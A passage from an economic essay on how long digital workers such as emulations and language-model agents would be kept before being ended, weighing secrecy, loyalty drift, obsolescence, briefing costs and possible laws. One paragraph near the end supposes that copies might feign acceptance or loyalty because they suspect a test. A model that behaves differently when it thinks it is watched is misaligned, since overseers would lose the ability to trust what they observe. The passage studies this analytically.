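Secrecy adds to the cost of keeping a worker, even one that never tires. Suppose a tireless auditor needs no upkeep and does one-hour jobs. A client thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that an auditor who remembers its books will eventually leak them, and a leak would cost the equivalent of 20,000 running hours. The expected loss is 2 running hours per job, which raises the cost of the kept auditor from 1 hour to 3. A copy that ends after the job costs 1.1, assuming it can't leak anything while it works. If the chance of a leak were one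 in a million, the expected loss would be only 0.02, and the client should accept the kept auditor at a total cost of 1.02.

The need for stable values is a similar reason to end a copy, but it doesn't usually require ending one after every task. Shulman wanted copies to end before their loyalties could change. If a worker's loyalties remain reliable for a month, its employer can keep it that long. The employer might have to end a copy sooner if the work itself was likely to change the copy's loyalties, as when an inspector spends all day listening to the people it inspects.

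Parallel work is a reason to start many copies but not to end them, as the example of the insurer showed.

Shulman and Bostrom add obsolescence, which would shorten even a tireless worker's life. Suppose a new edition of a digital worker is 5 per cent more productive but needs ten hours to learn the job. Its higher productivity would make up for the training time after 200 hours of work. If better editions appeared every month, many workers might last about a month, and those with valuable experience would last longer. Lives would be short by human standards, but their length would depend on how often new editions came out, not on how long a task took.

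Shulman and Bostrom note that rapid turnover would cause very many deaths relative to the number of minds alive at any time. A population of 1,000 working around the clock would lose 24,000 members a day if each lived for an hour, but about 33 a day if each lived for a month. Moral objections to disposable workers could therefore be much weaker, or at least concern far fewer deaths, if obsolescence rather than the need for rest or secrecy determined how long they lived.

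Language-model agents also have a cost unrelated to sleep, that of reprocessing old text. In the earlier example, it made one long session about 4.2 times as expensive as 20 fresh ones, even with caching. In this model, that is equivalent to more than three hours of upkeep per hour of work.

### What would settle each point

Once a human emulation exists, an employer could measure upkeep by starting many copies from one snapshot, giving them different amounts of sleep and leisure, and comparing their output over several months. Experiments on people could settle a smaller question now. An exam board could vary its markers' breaks and time how long they take on each paper, which would show whether six or 22 minutes of rest per hour is closer to the truth. For language-model agents, a firm can already run the same work in long and fresh sessions and compare quality and cost.

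The briefing cost is the easiest to measure in advance. Researchers could hand a half-finished job from one worker to another with written notes, and time how long the newcomer takes to catch up. Human lawyers would be a reasonable guide to emulated ones, because both would have to read the notes in the same way. The experiment by Qin and colleagues already provides some evidence about agents. Keeping their history gave two agents a head start of about nine minutes on half-hour tasks. If those nine minutes were counted as briefing, they would add 0.3 to the cost of a useful hour, three times as much as in the base case.

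Firms already have records of how output rises with experience, but these can mislead. Shaw and Lazear found that pay rose much more slowly than output during the first year and a half, so a study that estimated learning from wages would have missed much of it. They also found that workers who stayed longer had produced more and learned faster from early on. A comparison of veterans with recruits therefore reflects both the benefit of experience and the tendency of better workers to stay. Copying would remove this problem, because a firm could compare a veteran with a copy of the same worker from before the experience.

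The forecast depends on how much of a veteran's advantage a successor can get from a snapshot or a set of notes. Researchers can test the notes now by keeping one group of agents with the same client for six months and replacing another group every day with fresh agents that read their predecessors' notes. Most tests so far have used much shorter series of tasks. Nobody can yet test how well an old snapshot of a human mind would do.

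Willingness is harder to observe, partly because someone who readily agrees to be copied may produce a very unwilling copy. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, one participant, apparently Hanson, argued that selection needn't be strong if many people are willing to create copies that will earn low wages. Another replied that some people would agree with almost no assurances about the copy's fate, because they wouldn't identify with it.

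Researchers could settle whether copies accept their end by observing them in their last hour, when they know which copy they are and have some real chance to refuse. That requires emulations, and even then the results might be hard to interpret. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, and thinks those in unusual situations will be especially loyal because they suspect a test. That suspicion would benefit an employer, but it would make it harder for a researcher to tell whether the copies truly accepted their end, because an obedient copy might only be waiting for the test to finish.

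The most useful observation about law would be how employers respond when a government charges them for ending copies. A small charge should lead them to use each copy for longer, and a large one should lead them to keep workers on or move elsewhere. Nobody can observe this yet, because recent AI laws in California and New York set no such charge. But AI companies could measure the cost of one possible rule now by storing the full text of every session for a month and calculating the share of their spending that took.

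Legislators would also have to decide who counts as a person. One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested treating all the copies of one individual as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and a basic income regardless of its size. The unit would decide for itself which members to end, so there would be no charge for ending a copy. Another participant objected that if a unit could kill its members without penalty, it could presumably abuse them too. A rule that forbade only abuse might still be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide whether one member's threat to delete another was abuse or an ordinary staffing decision.
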